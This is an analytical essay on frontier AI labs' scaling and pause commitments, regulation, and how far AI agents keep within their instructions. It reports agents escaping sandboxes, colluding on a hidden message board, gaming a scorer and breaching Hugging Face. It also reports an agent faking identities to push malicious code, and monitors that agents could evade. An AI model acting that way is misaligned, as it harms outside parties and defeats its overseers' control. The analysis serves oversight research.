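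Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Anthropic pledged to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures. The pledge lasted through several revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

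Anthropic worded its pledge like a binding rule, but it also checked its own compliance and could change the wording. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which few firms under outside inspection could do after missing a deadline.

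In May 2025 Anthropic first used its third level of safeguards. That same month it narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument may be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept it before the change took effect.

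### The conditions in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
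- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. The old pledge would have required a pause then too, while the new policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July and still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

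Version 3.0 also moved from rules towards a standard, in Kaplow's sense. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now focuses on the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they rely heavily on the point that competitors' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

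### What took the pledge's place

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company grades its progress in public. One goal was to build a system that finds ways round Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal, chose the test and graded the result itself, reporting in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

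The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism. In February the company said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots. Since April the oversight trust has been able to request an outside review.

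About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not what results they produced. Audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme have the same limitation. Even so, Anthropic strengthened the checks on itself while weakening the rule, and outsiders can now learn more about its risks than before.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

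Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

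The third reason rests on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is coherent, but any developer can make it by pointing to the others. It also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, which outsiders cannot test. The pledge would have mattered most when rivals were close enough to get ahead during a pause, but the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation.

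*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a mixed verdict. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and it sees value in the new reports, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. The main risk it identifies is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

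Other critics object to Anthropic's overall direction. In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

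It is hard to say how much protection the old pledge gave. Anthropic credits the policy with better safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biological content, but does not list a pause among its successes. The threat of a pause may have helped push the company to build those safeguards. If so, the effects of loosening the pledge would appear gradually, as the company did safety work later or less thoroughly.

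### OpenAI's earlier change

OpenAI adopted a policy called the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the original version, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on competitors' actions ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

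OpenAI's requirements apply unless a competitor behaves badly, so the company has to justify loosening them. By contrast, Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors behave well. On paper, OpenAI's exception is therefore narrower, though OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions for it are met.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back work or products in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, and OpenAI gave details the following month in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The table also includes GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI shelved, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

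| Date (2026) | Company | What had happened | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks |
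| 20 September | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Early training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks |

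Three of the four cases from August and September followed an incident. One of these was OpenAI's first pause, which came after the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The fourth case followed a failed internal test, and it is the best example of restraint working as intended because OpenAI acted on that warning before the public could use the model.

The companies have said little about the cost. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at a real competitive cost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". Neither company published a figure, and both have reason to stress their sacrifices. A pause in training can also free computing power for customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie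 promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7 percent higher after the company announced the November delay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but one morning's share price is a poor measure of what the delay will cost. Some investors may have cared more about Amodei's call, in the same essay, for laws that would also slow his competitors.

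### What the pauses achieved

After pausing training in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, limited internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

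Most of this is OpenAI's own account. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal system earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified this.

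Nobody can say how many accidents the pauses prevented, because no comparable company had the same incidents and kept training. A month without incidents after a pause would be weak evidence that the pause worked, because companies pause after unusually bad events and would probably have fewer incidents afterward anyway. The August pause did not prevent every later incident, since the research model got out on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run.

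The looser commitments do not obviously explain the incidents either. The breaches by Anthropic's models began in April, two months after version 3.0, but they happened in tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The old pledge dealt with capability thresholds, so it would probably not have caught such a mistake.

Anthropic came closest to planned restraint when it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It also began moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

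Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan reports that rumours had spread in the industry the weekend before that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. Even if Amodei is right that the delay was entirely proactive, it is a single decision that the company can reverse.

### Why it is hard to hold back alone

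A table of payoffs shows the problem. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to wait until their safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B holds back | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A goes on | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by going ahead in either case, and so does B. Both go ahead and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

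A penalty can change this. Going on gains a company at most 2 points, so a fine F that a regulator imposes with probability p is enough to deter it if:

p × F > 2

A regulator that misses violations needs a much larger fine. A fine of 3 is enough if it catches every violation, but the fine must be more than 8 if it catches one in four.

Companies can also restrain each other without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other goes on once, and then goes on for ever. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back is then at least as good as going on if:

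3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/2.

Restraint can last if the companies care enough about later rounds. A company that expects the next generation of models to decide the race will care less about those rounds and has more reason to keep going.

Each company must also be able to see what the other does. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but agreement looked difficult. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a procedure for such a pause. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses related work, and other developers do the same once notified. They resume only when certain safety thresholds are met. In the simplest version, only public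 pressure enforces the pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the payoffs are better than such a table suggests. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If holding back earned a company more than 2 extra points in recruits, customers and reputation, it would work as well as a fine. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for his view. But a rival can copy a framework with little effort, whereas a long pause would delay its work.

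Amodei would like every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which suggests that a company acting alone will accept less restraint than it wants for the whole industry.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. If an accident would mainly harm the public, even the choice that is best for both companies may be too risky for everyone else.

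### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
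- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and no federal agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no technical standards for what the auditors must test. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration had considered giving the accord legal force.

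The companies agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. They will hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, they will have outside auditors within about three months of their promise, whereas Responsible Care took more than 16 years. But an auditor hired by the company, without a regulator's backing, can only report a problem to people who may ignore it.

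Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. According to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company gave the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Binding law in the states and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least about $500 million, a threshold that Lawfare describes as a way to spare smaller firms.

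These laws add the penalties that voluntary promises lack, but the penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about a thousandth of one percent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November. The laws also let each company decide how strict its framework should be, which rewards a company for promising little.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements and keeps its more ambitious goals in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says the policy covers only the risks it considers most important, and that legal requirements may differ. According to thezvi, this arrangement shows that companies can hand in one document for the law and another "for real". California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but not simply for missing a goal in the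 scaling policy.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, much as approved codes do under British workplace law. But legislators can also loosen rules. In July 2026, the EU postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

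Anthropic now asks for tougher laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei added mandatory audits and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they complied with that law. On the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones.

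## AI agents trusted to keep within their instructions

AI companies' promises depend on managers who can weigh a danger and stop the work, but the companies also rely on restraint in their products. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using software tools, can often do far more on a computer than its task requires, and its maker relies on training to keep it to the task. In July 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI and by the British government took harmful action against outside people and organisations that their tasks did not involve. The incidents show that such conduct is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is because both testers had left off safeguards that ordinary products have.

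### Limits on access and trained restraint

A technical limit holds whatever the agent attempts, unless the limit has a flaw. For example, an agent without an internet connection cannot send a company's files to a stranger. A permission request is an outside check that makes the agent wait for a person's approval. With trained restraint, the agent has all the access it needs to do harm, and only its training keeps it from doing so. An instruction such as "don't touch the customer database" is worded like a rule, but whether the agent follows it also depends on training.

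AI agents don't face most of the pressures that restrain people. A motorcyclist can get hurt and a trucker can lose his job, but an agent that deletes the wrong files suffers nothing comparable. Its maker may lose customers and so has a reason to train it for restraint, but that loss doesn't give the agent itself a reason to hold back.

An agent can also exceed its instructions while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from incidents with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared system and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, and it is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

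### Why people stop reading the requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before changing a file or running a command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. They could avoid the requests with a sandbox, which takes work to set up and maintain, or with a setting that turned off all permission checks. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

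When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 97 percent of the requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

Anthropic tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

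The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers may guard real projects more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. Still, the result resembles what happens to drivers who supervise a reliable car, and it is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is.

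An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Actions that the check classifies as safe now go ahead without a request for approval. Anthropic therefore gave up routine human approval but kept an outside check on the agent.

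In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that people who carefully review every action may be worse off with the automatic check.

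Data from real sessions also favour the automatic check, though less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Users who kept manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

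Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic check for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work touches other teams. This is sensible, because a mistake there would harm colleagues who have not agreed to the risk.

### Judgement or rules

Companies also have to decide what kind of restraint to train. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company weighs clear rules and decision procedures against good judgement, and mostly chooses judgement.

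Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but objects that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. If a rule forbids an agent to delete any file without asking, an agent working overnight will stop at the first temporary file it needs to delete. If the rule exempts the temporary folder, the agent may delete a colleague's only copy of a report saved there. Anthropic wants the model to understand the reason for a limit so that it can handle cases like these. It compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of a rigid checklist.

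The constitution still contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints". One is that Claude must never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. For conduct this dangerous, predictability matters more than avoiding an occasional wrong result. These prohibitions are absolute in their wording, but Claude learns them through training, as it learns everything else, and could break them if the training failed. A separate filter that blocks the model's answer is a hard constraint in a stricter sense, and Anthropic also uses such filters against biological weapons.

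OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". An earlier version put more emphasis on who may change what, letting users and developers customise a model's behaviour within boundaries set by platform-level rules. But under its section on staying within bounds, the model was also meant to use judgement in balancing users' autonomy against precautions, so the two companies differ mainly in emphasis.

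The main objection to judgement is that outsiders can't easily check it. A tester can establish whether an agent contacted a stranger without permission, but careful people may disagree about whether it gave the right weight to the stranger's interests. Montana's police had the same difficulty deciding whether a driver's speed was "reasonable". In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar considers the constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency because it gives examples and ranks its priorities, but thinks it could have gone further.

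The comparison with senior professionals is also weaker than it looks. A hospital trusts a senior doctor after watching her work for years, and she can lose her licence. Doctors differ in their weaknesses, whereas thousands of copies of one model share the same ones. In the companies' favour, a developer can test a model in thousands of situations before release, which no hospital can do with a doctor. These tests help only if they include the kind of situation in which the model's restraint fails.

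### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

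OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, with no access to the wider internet and no contact with agents on other tasks. It left off the safeguards its products use because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.

From 8 July, agents found ways past the barriers and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next few days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which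 OpenAI sells. The company reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test in which agents were probing the research network. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which they had first broken into on 26 June. It repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

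### Why the agents left their task

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four causes: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of other agents' goals. The second has the clearest numbers behind it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

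(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways, and agents that worked longer had more time to find the board. Still, the pattern resembles that of the truckers who could not meet their schedules within the legal hours, and it suggests that an instruction is hardest to keep when the task can't be done without breaking it.

OpenAI and METR describe the motive for the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that most already had a way to produce the hidden data and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their reasoning, these agents assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have passed without the attack. OpenAI also reports that many agents kept going because of this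 mistaken assumption, so the two accounts overlap.

The agents showed no sign of wanting to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its report on the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One stopped because it had no authority to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as permission and continued.

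A few agents left the message board after identifying the activity as unethical, and one agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a dataset. These refusals show that training had produced some restraint, but that restraint depended heavily on what the other agents were doing.

Training had also rewarded some of the wrong conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI also trains models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this led some of them to seek out other agents when they lacked the tool. These examples suggest that any trained tendency, even a useful one such as cooperation, can generalise badly, as Anthropic worries that rules do.

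METR's report is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves and had no mandate to examine how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

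### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. Its agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

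In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it warned that several cases had come close to succeeding and had been stopped by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The agents had less guidance than those at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain their behavior. AISI admits that it had judged open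 internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the runs were independent, but they were not. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, so the ten runs count as fewer than ten separate observations. Comparing the two models is also a poor test of Anthropic's constitution against OpenAI's Model Spec, because the models differ in much more than their governing documents.

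### What the rates mean for ordinary use

Agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned action in about 8 percent of runs, but AISI cannot yet say how likely this is outside the tests. The agents were given a hacking task and open internet access, with filters missing, and the developers do not offer the models to the public in that form.

A test that counts only completed attacks measures skill as well as restraint. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 20 percent of runs, but one nearly always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in four. Their rates of completed attacks would be close to 20 and 5 percent, even though both are equally inclined to leave their task. The model that succeeds more often is still more dangerous to the people it might attack.

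OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than AISI's, but ordinary coding rarely gives an agent reason to attack anyone. A model could be more careful than Sol in everyday work and still go further beyond its scope in an extreme test. OpenAI is also assessing its own product, and it later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model did not reliably stay within its scope.

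Estimating a rate for ordinary use from a test result requires knowing how often ordinary tasks resemble the test, and nobody has published a reliable figure for that. In AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds 10 times in 122. If they did so equally often on ordinary tasks like the test, and one task in 100,000 were like it, a million tasks would lead to about one such case. If one task in 1,000 were like it, there would be about 82.

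The Hugging Face breach shows how much an agent's situation affects whether it keeps within its instructions. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and 700 of them, at most a few percent, joined the attack. The overall rate was low mainly because few agents found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

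OpenAI reported that the tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. This is evidence that ordinary users face a lower risk than the July tests suggest. But a hundredfold reduction from 10 percent would still leave one case in 1,000, and OpenAI made the measurement itself, after the event. The reduction also came partly from outside the model, so a developer who uses the same model with different software may not get the same reduction.

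Both organisations have since tightened their technical limits. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

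### A million tasks without a violation

Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without a serious violation. By the 3/n bound, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would have about one violation every 46 years, while a company whose customers run ten million tasks a day would have 30 every day.

OpenAI's simulation is much smaller. Even if none of its 54,000 tasks had contained a serious violation, the bound would be one in 18,000 tasks, or about 56 per million.

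The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed every violation. If people or monitors detect only a share c of them, a clean record of n tasks gives:

p ≈ 3/(c × n)

At the 13.6 percent detection rate of Anthropic's testers, a million tasks with no reported violations would be consistent with about 22 violations per million. A record that relies on tired users to report problems is therefore much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

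Violations by agents can also come in clusters, because copies of a model share the same flaws. At OpenAI, hundreds of copies joined one attack within a day. A million tasks may therefore provide little more information than a few thousand different situations. When the company updates the model or gives it new tools, its past record becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave.
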